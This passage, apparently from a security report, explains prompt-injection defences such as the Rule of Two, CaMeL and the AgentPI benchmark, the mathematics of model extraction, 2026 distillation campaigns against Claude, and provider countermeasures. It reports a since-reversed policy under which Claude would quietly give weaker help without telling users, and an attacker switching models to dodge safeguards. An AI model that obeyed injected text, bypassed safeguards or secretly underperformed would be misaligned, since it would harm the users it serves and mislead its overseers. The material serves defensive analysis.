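Few deployers are in a position to rebuild an agent around labels and an interpreter. Meta's "Agents Rule of Two", which Willison's series *Prompt injection* (2025) covered in November 2025, is much simpler. In a single session, an agent should have no more than two of these three properties:

- It processes untrusted input.
- It can access sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change something or communicate with the outside.

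An agent that needs all three should have human supervision or another reliable check on its actions. The rule resembles Willison's "lethal trifecta" but adds the ability to change things, so it covers harm such as deleting a database as well as data theft.

The wholesaler's assistant has all three properties whenever it reads the mail. The firm could divide the work between two agents. One would read incoming mail and show the manager plain-text summaries, with no way to send anything. The other would make payments and write messages using only what the manager had typed. The manager would have to copy invoice totals from one to the other, which is the kind of chore the assistant was meant to remove.

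The rule is only a first test, though. The agent that reads suppliers' web pages and pays saved payees passed the trifecta test, and it might pass this one too if the firm doesn't consider the payment account a sensitive system.

David C reports an even shorter rule from a discussion involving Willison: when a model processes information from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. A stranger can't search the manager's mailbox, so an assistant that has just read a stranger's email shouldn't be able to either. Like the other system designs, this limits what the agent can do. Willison (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, quotes researchers from IBM, Google, Microsoft and elsewhere who say their designs protect agents by preventing them from solving arbitrary tasks.

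### Eight defences on tasks that need context

The 2026 review by Wang and colleagues covers 78 papers, of which 41 propose defences. The researchers judged that 34 of the 41 couldn't handle context-dependent tasks, such as following a checklist in a document. Because existing benchmarks mostly omit such tasks, these defences can look more useful than they are.

To measure this, they built AgentPI, a benchmark with five kinds of task that depend on context. In one, the agent must choose between two actions based on what it finds. In another, the user has told it to follow the instructions in a particular file. Of the eight defences they tested with GPT-4o-mini as the agent, four changed the prompt and four controlled the agent's tools or checked its actions.

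No defence left the agent trustworthy, useful and fast all at once. Changing the prompt kept it fast and useful but made it hardly any safer. Progent and MELON almost eliminated attacks that switched the agent to a different tool or abused instructions it had permission to follow. They did little against attacks that altered a parameter, a calculation or the facts behind a decision, because the rules allowed the resulting tool call.

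Agents with Progent also completed fewer than 30% of the tasks when there was no attack, although its designers had found, on older benchmarks, that agents remained about as useful with it as before. They ran faster than an undefended agent, but only because Progent refused so many tasks early. Task Shield, which uses another language model to check whether each action serves the user's goal, took about three times as long as an undefended agent, and MELON took almost twice as long.

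GPT-4o-mini was already a small, old model when the review appeared, and a stronger one might complete more tasks under the same rules. The eight defences didn't include CaMeL or any specially trained model. This makes the review weak evidence about the best protection available now, but its criticism of the benchmarks still holds, and the later results on parameter poisoning support that criticism.

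### The dispute over a solution

In December 2025, two organisations with very different interests concluded that prompt injection may never be fully fixed. David C of the National Cyber Security Centre doubted that there would ever be a fix as complete as the one for SQL injection. Two weeks later, OpenAI compared prompt injection to scams aimed at people and called it "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'", though it expected to keep reducing the risk.

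By the summer of 2026, Anthropic sounded more confident. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Willison (2026) quotes Anthropic's Cat Wu as saying "we've pretty much mitigated every attack". Test results had certainly improved. Fable 5.1 resisted nearly all of Gray Swan's benchmark attacks, and auto mode had its clean result.

Sceptics can reply that most of these results come from tests against attackers who hadn't practised on the exact system. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr and colleagues (2025) broke most of the published defences they tried by adapting their attacks to each one. Opus 5 did far worse against an attacker that had trained on the test's scenarios, and Rehberger's attack on auto mode came within weeks of its clean result. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* conjectures that persistent attackers will always get past defences that rely on a model to separate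 instructions from data.

Willison (2025) rejects the idea that a small failure rate is good enough, arguing that parameterised queries, applied correctly, stop SQL injection every time, and that nobody could safely run a database if they worked only 99% of the time. A developer who makes a mistake with these queries can correct the code and restore full protection, but when a model fails once in a thousand attempts, there is no equivalent line of code to correct.

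The developers can also reasonably answer that an agent often replaces a person, and people approve bad requests and fall for forged invoices. If auto mode catches more dangerous commands than the user did, switching to it makes that user safer even if it is imperfect. A lower success rate also makes attacks more expensive, and many criminals will look for an easier target. This answer is strongest for an agent whose mistakes are easy to reverse. It is weaker when one attacker can send the same email to thousands of agents that share a model, because copies of a model differ much less than people do in what fools them.

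Sceptics and developers disagree partly over what would count as a solution. The sceptics have the better case that a model alone cannot guarantee it will ignore injected text, and OpenAI itself concedes that deterministic guarantees are difficult. But the 2026 results favour the developers' view that injection is becoming rarer and harder, at least for attacks not tailored to the target.

CaMeL complicates the sceptics' comparison with databases. Its fixed plan works much like a parameterised query, because outside text can fill in a blank but can't change the command. If the interpreter and rules are correct, that protection holds however clever the attacker is. CaMeL can't tell whether an invoice is fraudulent, just as a parameterised query doesn't check whether the name typed into the blank is true. The bigger difference is that programmers usually know their database commands in advance,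 while people buy agents partly for tasks they can't specify until they have read something. No design yet offers a comparable guarantee for those tasks, and David C suggests that a system which can't tolerate the remaining risk may not be a good use for a language model.

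## Model extraction

Someone who extracts a model wants the model itself, not the mailbox or payment service it can reach. An attacker can copy a model through its answers because each one carries some information about how the model works.

### What the copy contains

The closest kind of copy reproduces the model's parameters. A looser copy may have different parameters but gives the same answers as the original to every input. The loosest matches the original's performance only on a particular kind of task, such as writing code. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) follows earlier research in calling the second kind of match "fidelity" and the third "accuracy". A copy with perfect fidelity repeats the original's mistakes, even though avoiding them would improve its performance on the task.

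Methods for copying a whole network with high fidelity work on small, simple networks. Carlini and colleagues noted in 2024 that none of these methods scaled to commercial language models, so the disputes between AI companies are about copying a model's capabilities.

Extraction copies a model through its answers rather than by stealing the files that hold its parameters, or weights. A thief with those files has the exact model and can run it the same day, but has to get into the provider's systems or recruit an employee. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, points out that US companies have invested heavily in guarding their weights, and that extraction bypasses all of that protection.

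Distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another, is also a standard technique that many developers use with permission. Black Forest Labs distilled its premium image generator into smaller models that anyone can download, and OpenAI sells tools for distilling its models into customised versions. The training can be identical whether or not the provider has agreed to it.

People also confuse extraction with the disclosure of a system prompt. In *What We Can Learn from Claude's Fable 5.1 System Prompt*, Breunig (2026) discusses a copy of Anthropic's prompt from a public collection of leaked prompts. Under this prompt, Claude should use lists when they make an answer clearer, but never when declining a task. It should also avoid the words "genuinely" and "honestly", never tell anyone that self-harm helps, and make as many tool calls as a good answer needs and no more.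 Breunig reads the rule about "honestly" as a quick fix for a habit that training had failed to remove.

A rival could learn something about Anthropic's product decisions from this prompt. But the prompt contains none of the model's parameters, and pasting it into another model would only change that model's formatting, such as by making it use fewer bullet points. Disclosing a prompt is a greater security risk when a developer has put a password or key in it.

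### A linear model from three answers

The mathematics of extraction is easiest to follow in a model much simpler than Claude. Suppose a credit agency sells the wholesaler scores for new customers. Its model multiplies the customer's years in business by one weight, multiplies the number of late payments by another, and adds a constant:

score = w₁ × years + w₂ × late payments + b

The agency keeps w₁, w₂ and b secret. But each score the wholesaler buys is an equation with those three unknowns, and three independent equations determine three unknowns. Suppose the wholesaler has bought these scores in the normal course of business:

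| Customer | Years | Late payments | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1 | 53.32 |
| B | 4 | 1 | 59.86 |
| C | 2 | 3 | 44.08 |

Customers A and B differ only by two years in business, so 2w₁ = 59.86 − 53.32 and w₁ = 3.27. Customers A and C differ only by two late payments, so 2w₂ = 44.08 − 53.32 and w₂ = −4.62. Putting both weights into A's equation gives b = 51.40. The wholesaler now has the whole model and can calculate further scores without buying them.

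The equations have to be independent. If all three customers had one late payment, comparing them would not show how much a late payment changes the model's output, so the wholesaler could not separate w₂ from b.

*Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) showed that the same reasoning applied to commercial services. A linear model with d weights and a constant has d + 1 unknowns, so d + 1 independent exact answers determine it. Many services used logistic regression, which converts a linear score into a probability by a known formula. Anyone can reverse the formula to recover the score, so exact probabilities also determine the model. The researchers trained two such models in their own Amazon accounts, then reproduced them from 650 and 1,485 answers. Both copies agreed with the originals on every input tested, and each took at most two and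 a half minutes to produce.

Rounding weakens the attack because each answer then fits a range of possible models. This is what the wholesaler would calculate from rounded scores:

| | Exact scores | Whole numbers | Nearest ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight for years | 3.27 | 3.5 | 5 |
| Weight for late payments | −4.62 | −4.5 | −5 |
| Constant | 51.40 | 50.5 | 45 |
| Predicted score after ten years with no late payments | 84.1 | 85.5 | 95 |

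An attacker can still make a usable copy when the outputs are rounded to whole numbers. Rounding to the nearest ten makes the copy poor, but it also makes the product worse for honest customers. Tramèr and colleagues found much the same with real models. Rounding probabilities to four or five decimal places made no difference, and rounding to two or three weakened the attack without defeating it.

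A service can go further and return only a verdict, such as "accept" or "refuse". With only verdicts, the researchers needed an average of 827 answers to match a linear model on 99% of inputs, about 20 times as many as with exact scores. For small neural networks they needed about 108,000, and they weren't sure that copying would still be cheaper than paying for ordinary use of the service.

### The width of a language model

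A large language model has billions of parameters and isn't linear, so nobody can solve for all of them in this way. Its last step is linear, though. Before choosing the next token, the model condenses the whole text so far into a list of numbers whose length is the model's width. It then scores every token in its vocabulary by taking a weighted sum of those numbers, with different weights for each token.

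A tiny model might have a width of two and a vocabulary of three words. It would condense any text to two numbers, p and q, and give the three words scores of p, q and p + q. Because the third score is always the sum of the first two, plotting each set of scores as a point in three-dimensional space would put all the points on one plane. A plane has two dimensions, so someone who saw only the scores could infer that the model's width is two.

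Real models have the same structure on a larger scale. Versions of Meta's LLaMA from 2023 calculated 32,000 scores from between 4,096 and 8,192 numbers. If h is the list of numbers and W the table of weights in the last layer, the scores are

z = W × h

and every possible z lies in a space with no more dimensions than h has entries. With a large enough variety of full score lists, the number of dimensions they fill will normally equal the width.

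Carlini and colleagues checked this on six open models whose widths were public. The estimate was within one of the true width for every model except the smallest, GPT-2 Small, where it was 757 instead of 768 because, they found, the model effectively uses only 757 of its dimensions.

With OpenAI's permission, they then measured the widths of five of its commercial models, and OpenAI confirmed every figure. The older models ada and babbage had widths of 1,024 and 2,048. For less than $20, the researchers also recovered the last layer of both, apart from a transformation that can't be determined from the models' answers. OpenAI asked them not to publish the width of GPT-3.5 Turbo. In the same month, Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024) independently estimated it at about 4,096 in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*.

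A rival can use the width to roughly estimate a model's size, which companies often keep secret. The last layer alone can't answer questions or write code. Carlini and colleagues saw no immediate practical use for it and no obvious way to extend the method to a second layer. Their result mattered because outsiders had never before recovered exact parameters from a commercial language model. Finlayson and colleagues see a benefit in the leak, because customers could use it to check whether a provider has quietly changed the model they pay for.

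No commercial service returned full lists of scores, but OpenAI and Google reported the scores of the most likely tokens and let customers raise or lower the odds of chosen tokens. An attacker could combine the two features to work out the remaining scores. Both companies changed their APIs after the researchers warned them. A customer dates OpenAI's change to about 4 March 2024 in a discussion on its developer forum, *Does logit_bias remove tokens from top_logprobs?* From then on, adjusting a token's odds no longer affected which scores the API reported, although customers could see the top 20 scores instead of the top five.

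In *Extracting Model Precision from 20 Logprobs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues used just those 20 scores to infer the number format in which a model does its final calculations. They found that OpenAI had moved to a more compact format between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. The number format reveals much less about a model than a whole layer does.

### The campaigns of February 2026

A company can copy a rival model's capabilities without access to its parameters by collecting the model's answers and training its own model on them. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (23 February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of doing this to Claude. It counted over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

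| Developer | Exchanges | Skills targeted |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning; grading answers; rewording politically sensitive questions to suit censorship |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Tool use, coding, data analysis, operating a computer, interpreting images |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding by agents; using and coordinating tools |

MiniMax accounts for about four-fifths of the total and DeepSeek, the best known of the three, for less than 1%. Anthropic caught the MiniMax campaign while it was still running. When Anthropic released a new Claude model, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

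Anthropic attributed each campaign "with high confidence". It matched account data to particular DeepSeek researchers and to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff, and compared the timing of MiniMax's traffic with the company's published product plans. In some cases other companies had seen the same activity. Readers have to trust Anthropic's account of this evidence, which sounds good, because it did not release the records. Anthropic also competes with all three developers and uses the campaigns to argue for export controls on chips, which it has long supported.

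Two other American companies made similar disclosures the same month. According to CNAS, Google reported a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts meant to draw out its models' reasoning, but didn't name who was behind it. OpenAI wrote to a congressional committee that DeepSeek employees had written code to collect answers from OpenAI's models and had found ways around its access restrictions, according to Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns* (2026).

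### Larger campaigns and China's reply

In June, Anthropic accused operators linked to Alibaba of extracting 28 million Claude responses (Ofonagoro, 2026, *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses*). In September, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) gave higher numbers. It attributes campaigns to seven Chinese companies and gives volumes for five of them.

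| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million |
| Moonshot AI | May to July | Over 23 million |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 |

The totals cover periods too different in length for a simple ranking. DeepSeek's total is about a twelfth of Alibaba's, but its daily traffic was more than half of Alibaba's. The totals also include exchanges that didn't produce new answers to copy, since Zhipu used most of its requests to have Claude clean up material it had already collected.

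Moonshot's case had victims besides Anthropic. Anthropic (2026) found that Moonshot had passed some of its customers' requests to Claude, shown them Claude's replies as if they came from its Kimi model, and kept at least some of the exchanges for training. In one ten-day period it passed on almost 300,000 requests. One engineer at a Chinese state-owned company revealed internal code and working credentials of several firms this way. DeepSeek did something similar, and Anthropic doubts that either company's customers knew. If the wholesaler had chosen one of these models for its assistant, the office manager's email might have gone to a company the wholesaler had no contract with.

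In a joint advisory on 8 September, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) also accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of large-scale distillation. The agencies call distillation the core of these companies' development strategy and consider it likely that the Chinese government knew.

Some details of this advisory are hard to reconcile with other facts. According to the advisory, DeepSeek copied from a list of American models "between late 2024 and mid-2025" to train R1 and V3. The list includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025, but DeepSeek had released R1 that January. The agencies may have meant later versions of R1 and V3, but the dates still don't fit. They also report that Moonshot took a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5. Anthropic's report describes Moonshot's traffic as going overwhelmingly to its Opus models, and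 mentions only one distillation case that involved its Fable or Mythos class. Both accounts could be true if the agencies had other sources. These discrepancies don't clear the companies, but they are a reason not to rely on the advisory for details.

On 30 September OpenAI announced that it had disrupted another campaign, aimed at its reasoning models, and linked the central group of accounts to Moonshot. Johnson (2026) noted in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* that the company offered no hard evidence for the link. Ruberry (2026) placed the announcement in the context of rising tension between the United States and China over AI in *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*.

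China's commerce ministry had answered the advisory on 9 September. A spokesperson called the allegations groundless and without legal basis, according to an article in the state-run Global Times (Chen and Li, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, 2026). The ministry described distillation as a neutral technique used by developers everywhere, including American ones, and threatened countermeasures if the US acted against Chinese companies. The exchange came shortly before planned talks between the two countries (ABC News, *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation*, 2026).

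The ministry is right about the technique, as the American agencies concede in their advisory. But its reply, as Chen and Li report it, doesn't address the false accounts, which are the more serious part of the complaint.

### What copying a capability requires

Copying a capability from another company's model takes weeks or months of access. Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, so developers there go through resellers known as transfer stations. The resellers open accounts in bulk with false identities and stolen cards, and some use API keys stolen from legitimate customers. Anthropic found one network running more than 20,000 accounts at once. When Anthropic bans an account, the reseller can replace it, so the buyer keeps access.

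Some companies copy a model using its conversations with other people, without querying it themselves. According to Anthropic, SenseTime bought transcripts of users' conversations with Claude from companies that had logged them, and MiniMax set up its own reseller through a shell company. The reseller offered only Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, and Anthropic infers that MiniMax created it to collect customers' conversations. A competitor can therefore obtain valuable answers through accounts whose users are doing ordinary work.

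The answers also have to be useful for training. Most of these campaigns targeted the model's reasoning, because it shows another model how to reach a good solution, while a final answer shows only the solution. Many American developers now hide the reasoning or show only a summary. CNAS distinguishes three other uses of a stronger model: inventing practice problems, removing errors from training data, and grading the weaker model's attempts. Grading works even when the stronger model's reasoning is hidden, because it only requires a judgement that one attempt is better than another. DeepSeek used Claude for this kind of grading.

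Finally, the copier needs the chips and skill to turn the answers into a better model. Anthropic cites the need for chips as an argument for export controls. Wildeford and Bearman, in *China Is Reverse-Engineering America's Best AI Models*, call integrating another model's outputs a research challenge, because the new data can interact unpredictably with existing training and doesn't always improve the result. The wholesaler could probably buy plenty of answers from a leading model, but it wouldn't know how to train a model on 13 million of them.

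### Whether copying is intrusion

In one respect, a distillation campaign looks like ordinary commercial use, since a customer asks for a piece of code, Claude writes it, and the customer pays. CNAS describes these campaigns as abuse of commercial services rather than malware or network intrusion, and notes that they fit poorly into existing US rules for sharing information about cyber threats.

Model extraction can involve unauthorised access, depending on how the copier gets access to the model. A company that buys answers under its own name and trains a competing model on them breaks its contract, but its access is authorised. If the provider has refused to serve it and it opens accounts under false names, it gains access by deception. If it uses a stolen API key, it has compromised a credential, whatever it then asks the model. The 2026 campaigns, as Anthropic describes them, relied heavily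 on false accounts and sometimes on stolen keys, so they involved unauthorised access even if copying alone doesn't count as such.

CNAS thinks using fraudulent credentials may be wire fraud under US law and may also violate the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking. Just Security considers that act a more direct fit than trade-secret law, because it is a new question whether a model's answers can be trade secrets when the provider sells them to the public. It also expects prosecutors to have trouble enforcing charges against people in China.

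It also isn't quite true that the model answered every query as its designers intended. Anthropic deliberately withholds Claude's full reasoning, and reports that Moonshot and DeepSeek found ways to recover it. Bypassing a control meant to keep something secret is closer to intrusion than asking for code is.

Another objection is that the accusers did the same thing first. Just Security acknowledges that American companies trained their models on material scraped from the internet and may have broken rules in doing so, and the commerce ministry makes a similar charge of a double standard. Fortune (2026) places Anthropic's February accusation in a long-running debate over what separates fraud from standard practice. The objection weakens the companies' claim to sympathy, and perhaps their claim to own what their models produce, but it has no bearing on whether someone opened 24,000 accounts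 under false pretences.

### How much capability transfers

Early research suggested that imitation was less effective than it looked. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Gudibande and colleagues trained small open models on ChatGPT's answers. The imitations picked up ChatGPT's confident style but not much of its knowledge. People who compared the results rated them as competitive with ChatGPT, but more targeted tests showed that they had closed little or none of the gap with ChatGPT, except on tasks that the copied answers covered heavily.

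That finding may not hold for the 2026 campaigns, which were far larger. The models in the 2023 study had at most 13 billion parameters and trained on at most 150 million tokens of copied text. CNAS quotes an estimate by Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI that the three February campaigns yielded between 150 billion and 400 billion tokens, at least a thousand times as much. The copiers in 2026 also started with strong models of their own and concentrated on particular skills. Gudibande and colleagues had found that imitation worked where the copied answers covered a task well, and that a better starting model helped. Their study looked only at imitating answers, while companies now also use the stronger model as a grader.

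CNAS compares Lambert's estimate with the 6.4 billion tokens of worked examples that DeepSeek is thought to have used to refine R1. It argues that even a third of the February total would exceed this "by orders of magnitude". A third would be 50 billion to 133 billion tokens, roughly 8 to 21 times the R1 set, which is one order of magnitude at most. The three companies didn't take equal shares, either. If all exchanges were about the same length, MiniMax's share would exceed the R1 set, but DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would come to between 1.4 billion and 3.6 billion tokens, which is less than the R1 set.

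More recent evidence that capability transfers is suggestive but thin:

- Anthropic reports that in its own research, distillation gave a significant boost in coding, tool use and reasoning, with fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected. It published no figures.
- Epoch AI, a research group, made limited measurements of publicly available distilled models and found meaningful gains on specific benchmarks, according to CNAS.
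- CNAS argues that well-run companies in a fiercely competitive market wouldn't spend so much effort on something that didn't pay.

The companies' effort is some evidence that distillation helps them a lot, but companies often try things that help only a little, and answers bought with stolen cards and keys are cheap. The American agencies reason similarly when they conclude from the campaigns' scale and sophistication that distillation is central to Chinese AI development. The volume of answers collected shows how much the companies wanted them, but it doesn't measure how much their models improved. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) notes that the disclosures don't quantify distillation's role in China's AI industry as a whole.

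A direct test would be to train the same model twice, once with the copied answers and once without. According to CNAS, no outsider can do this because it would require the Chinese company's starting model, its private training data, the copied answers, and training runs that cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Comparing finished models doesn't help much. Chinese models come closest to American ones in coding and science, but either successful copying or a decision to spend limited resources on the most profitable skills would produce that pattern.

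Wildeford and Bearman favour sanctions against the companies, but they call the size of the transfer "unclear and disputed" and stress that Chinese developers make real advances of their own. Their reading is fair, because although a capable developer can very probably speed up its work on a chosen skill by training on a better model's answers, nobody has publicly shown that this accounts for most of any Chinese model's ability.

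### Use of a copy in later intrusions

Extraction could contribute to other attacks if the copy lacks the original's safeguards. Claude refuses many requests for help with hacking, and its provider can ban a user who keeps asking. The provider can't ban users of a copy running on someone else's computers, and the copy refuses only if its makers train it to. If they publish the weights, anyone who downloads them can try to train the copy to stop refusing.

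Anthropic also reports that a model distilled from a leading one can help with dangerous biological or hacking tasks even when the copied exchanges contain little about either subject. This is plausible, since someone who reasons better about software in general will also be better at finding its flaws, but Anthropic hasn't published data for this finding either. Copying a model doesn't necessarily result in missing safeguards, because the developer can build its own. Models developed without any copying can also be released without safeguards. Just Security cites research suggesting that distillation can erode a model's safety training, a more modest and believable claim.

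Zhipu's campaign is the closest documented link between extraction and hacking. According to Anthropic, before Zhipu released GLM 5.3, it built hacking exercises from public lists of software vulnerabilities and used Claude Opus 4.6 mainly to grade solutions collected from another American model. Zhipu had first tried Anthropic's Fable model, but Fable's safeguards spoiled the results, so it switched to models whose protections its staff thought were weaker. At least one developer, then, has deliberately set out to copy hacking skill. Anthropic gives no measure of how much GLM 5.3 gained from it, and Zhipu may have wanted the skill for defensive products or a better benchmark score.

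An attacker can also practise on a copy in private. Tramèr and colleagues pointed this out for models that detect spam, malware or fraud. A spammer who tests drafts against the real filter may attract attention, but can test as many as they like against a copy until one gets through. Tramèr and colleagues also mention work from the same period in which other researchers built a substitute for a neural network and used it to find inputs likely to fool the original, so the danger has been demonstrated for small classifiers.

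An attacker may not need a copy to practise prompt injection, since anyone can rent most leading models. A private copy would offer some secrecy, because a provider may notice hundreds of injection attempts from one account. But an imperfect copy might be vulnerable to different attacks than the original, and making a good one costs far more than opening another account. Private practice is therefore a more convincing motive for copying a bank's fraud detector, which outsiders can't rent, than for copying Claude.

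## Controls on model extraction

A provider can rarely recognise model extraction from a single query. Anthropic gives an example prompt similar to many used in the campaigns it disclosed in February 2026. It asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst and support its findings with complete reasoning, which any consultant might also ask for. The campaigns were recognisable because variations of the prompt arrived tens of thousands of times, through hundreds of accounts, all aimed at the same narrow skill.

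With the other vectors, a defender can often judge a single event. A payment rule can block a transfer to a stranger, and a decoy key triggers an alarm the first time anyone uses it. To detect model extraction, the provider has to compare the behaviour of many customers, so most of its controls also affect people who aren't copying the model.

### Quotas

The simplest control is a limit on the number of exchanges each account can have with the model. The February campaigns made about 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 accounts, an average of roughly 670 each. The wholesaler's assistant makes 60 tool calls a day, each of which takes at least one exchange, so it would pass 670 by its third working week. A quota low enough to stop the average extraction account would soon stop the assistant too.

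Some accounts were used much more heavily than average. Anthropic reports that Moonshot made over 3.4 million exchanges through "hundreds" of accounts. Even if there were 999 accounts, they averaged more than 3,400 exchanges each, five times the overall average.

Suppose that 1,000 of the 24,000 accounts made half of all the exchanges, or 8,000 each, and the rest made about 350 each. A quota of 1,000 exchanges per account would cut the total from 16 million to 9 million. The reduction would last only until the copier opened more accounts, and one reseller's network already had over 20,000. CNAS found that CloseAI, a Chinese reseller, lists a "ban cost" among its ordinary operating expenses. Quotas and bans make copying more expensive, which may be enough to deter a small company but probably not a large one.

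### Less information in each answer

A provider can also reduce what each answer reveals. Withholding token scores makes it harder to recover a model's last layer, but it disadvantages developers who use the scores, for example to estimate how likely an answer is to be correct. Distillation still works without the scores, because the copier trains on the text itself.

Hiding the model's reasoning withholds more useful information from copiers, but also from honest customers. As *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) points out, a reasoning trace gives users some insight into how a model produced its answer, which helps them decide whether to trust it. If the office assistant picks the wrong invoice, the full reasoning may show why, while a summary may leave out the step that went wrong. Hiding the reasoning also doesn't always work. According to Anthropic, Moonshot and DeepSeek found ways to recover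 Claude's reasoning.

### Identity checks

Anthropic has tightened verification for educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, the routes that people most often exploited to set up fraudulent accounts. Students, researchers and small firms therefore face extra checks, though they may have little paperwork to prove who they are.

An identity check at registration establishes only who opened the account, so it doesn't help when the copier buys access from a reseller or uses a key stolen from a verified customer. Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, considers buying other people's conversations harder to stop than direct querying. When conversations are bought, every account may belong to a real person doing real work.

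### Patterns across accounts

CNAS sorts the evidence of copying into four kinds: the content of the requests, the identity of the sender, the network origin, and the sender's behaviour over time. Resellers can disguise the last three. They can't hide the prompt, because the model has to process it, but the prompt looks innocent by itself.

The evidence is also spread among companies with different reasons to look for it. The table summarises CNAS's account.

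| Company | What it can see | Reason to act |
|---|---|---|
| Developer running its own API | All four kinds of evidence, but only for its own service | Strong, because copying helps a rival |
| Cloud company hosting the model | Nearly everything about the requests it handles | Weaker, because it sells many developers' models and has promised its customers privacy |
| Router such as OpenRouter | Which customer sent a request, though the hosting firm may see only the router | Weak, because it earns money from volume |
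| Reseller of unauthorised access | Sometimes everything | None, because customers pay it to hide them |

Amazon Web Services guarantees that it does not share customers' prompts or the models' answers with the companies whose models it hosts. An attacker who splits extraction queries between a developer's own API and two cloud providers may look to each of them like a moderately busy customer.

Providers also have to avoid punishing honest customers, who vastly outnumber copiers. Suppose a provider has 10 million accounts, 24,000 of which belong to copiers. It could flag accounts for their prompts alone, or also require signs that several accounts are working together. With invented but plausible error rates, the results might be:

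| | Prompts alone | Prompts and signs of coordination |
|---|---|---|
| Copiers' accounts flagged | 21,600 (90%) | 14,400 (60%) |
| Honest accounts flagged | 99,760 (1%) | 998 (0.01%) |
| Share of flagged accounts that are copiers' | 18% | 94% |

Checking only the prompts catches more accounts that are copying the model, but more than four in five of the accounts it flags belong to legitimate users. The second method misses 9,600 copying accounts but is much safer to act on. Volume doesn't reliably identify copying either, because large companies' ordinary AI workloads produce some of the same signals, as eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026) notes.

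A provider has to store requests to compare them over time. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it began keeping all traffic to its most capable class of models for 30 days, including traffic that arrives through other companies' platforms. One stated purpose is to detect attacks that extend over many requests, as distillation does. Anthropic promises not to train on this data, logs every time an employee looks at it, and deletes it after 30 days in almost all cases. Still, customers can't use these models without having their prompts stored, and the thefts from Together AI and other hosting firms are a good reason to want no stored copy.

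### The distillation classifier in Claude Fable 5

Fable 5 also came with a classifier for distillation attempts, alongside others for hacking, biology and chemistry. According to Anthropic's system card, a flagged request in Claude's apps goes to the latest Opus model instead (Opus 4.8 at launch), and the user sees a notice. Through the API, Anthropic blocks the request by default and returns a reason, though developers can choose to have it sent to Opus instead.

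The classifier lowers the quality of the outputs a copier collects but doesn't stop the collection. Opus 4.8 is a strong model, and most of the Moonshot traffic that Anthropic described in September went to Opus models. The control therefore mainly protects the newest model's lead, and it may not have fully done so. Chow (2026) reports in *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic* that about six weeks after the release, the White House official Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot of distilling Fable 5 on a large scale. If he was right, a lot of distillation traffic got past the classifier. Anthropic gave no figure in its launch post for how many attempts the classifier catches.

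The classifier's mistakes affect honest customers. Anthropic said at launch that it had put coverage before precision to release the model sooner, and that harmless requests would sometimes trigger its safeguards. More than 95% of early sessions involved no handover to an older model. That figure covers all the classifiers, so the one for distillation affected fewer than 5% of sessions, and probably far fewer. Even so, a single block can disrupt work. If it came after the office assistant had paid the cleaning company but before it had told them, the manager would have to work out which half of the job was done. A handover can also add risk, because the older model may be easier to fool with injected text, as happened with the hacking classifier.

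### Visible and hidden countermeasures

Honest customers can learn what has happened from a notice or an error message, but copiers can also learn which of their requests the provider has recognised. In their September advisory, the NSA, CISA and FBI recommended a less visible response, in which providers "subtly alter" their answers to suspected copiers to make those answers less useful to them.

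Anthropic had tried something similar three months earlier, for a different purpose. Fable 5's original system card described a safeguard against requests for help building leading AI models, such as designing the systems that train them. The model would give less effective help without telling the user. *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) drew attention to the passage the day after the release. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Zvi) called the policy a serious mistake and reported that Anthropic reversed it within 48 hours, after a strongly negative reaction. Anthropic now treats these requests like the others, with a visible handover, and its distillation classifier had always been visible.

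Whether hidden changes are acceptable depends mostly on how often the provider mistakes honest customers for attackers. In the first column of the example above, almost 100,000 honest customers would get worse answers and couldn't complain because they wouldn't know. With the second method, about 1,000 would. The changes may not stay secret anyway, since the agencies report that Chinese companies already run quality checks to detect whether a provider has tampered with its answers.

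### Reasoning that trains badly

Researchers are trying to make a model's visible reasoning useless for training other models while keeping it useful to readers. If this worked well, a provider could apply it to everyone without guessing who was copying. *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026) proposes rewriting the reasoning. Antidistillation sampling, an earlier method, instead changes how the model picks each token, favouring tokens that would probably hinder another model's training.

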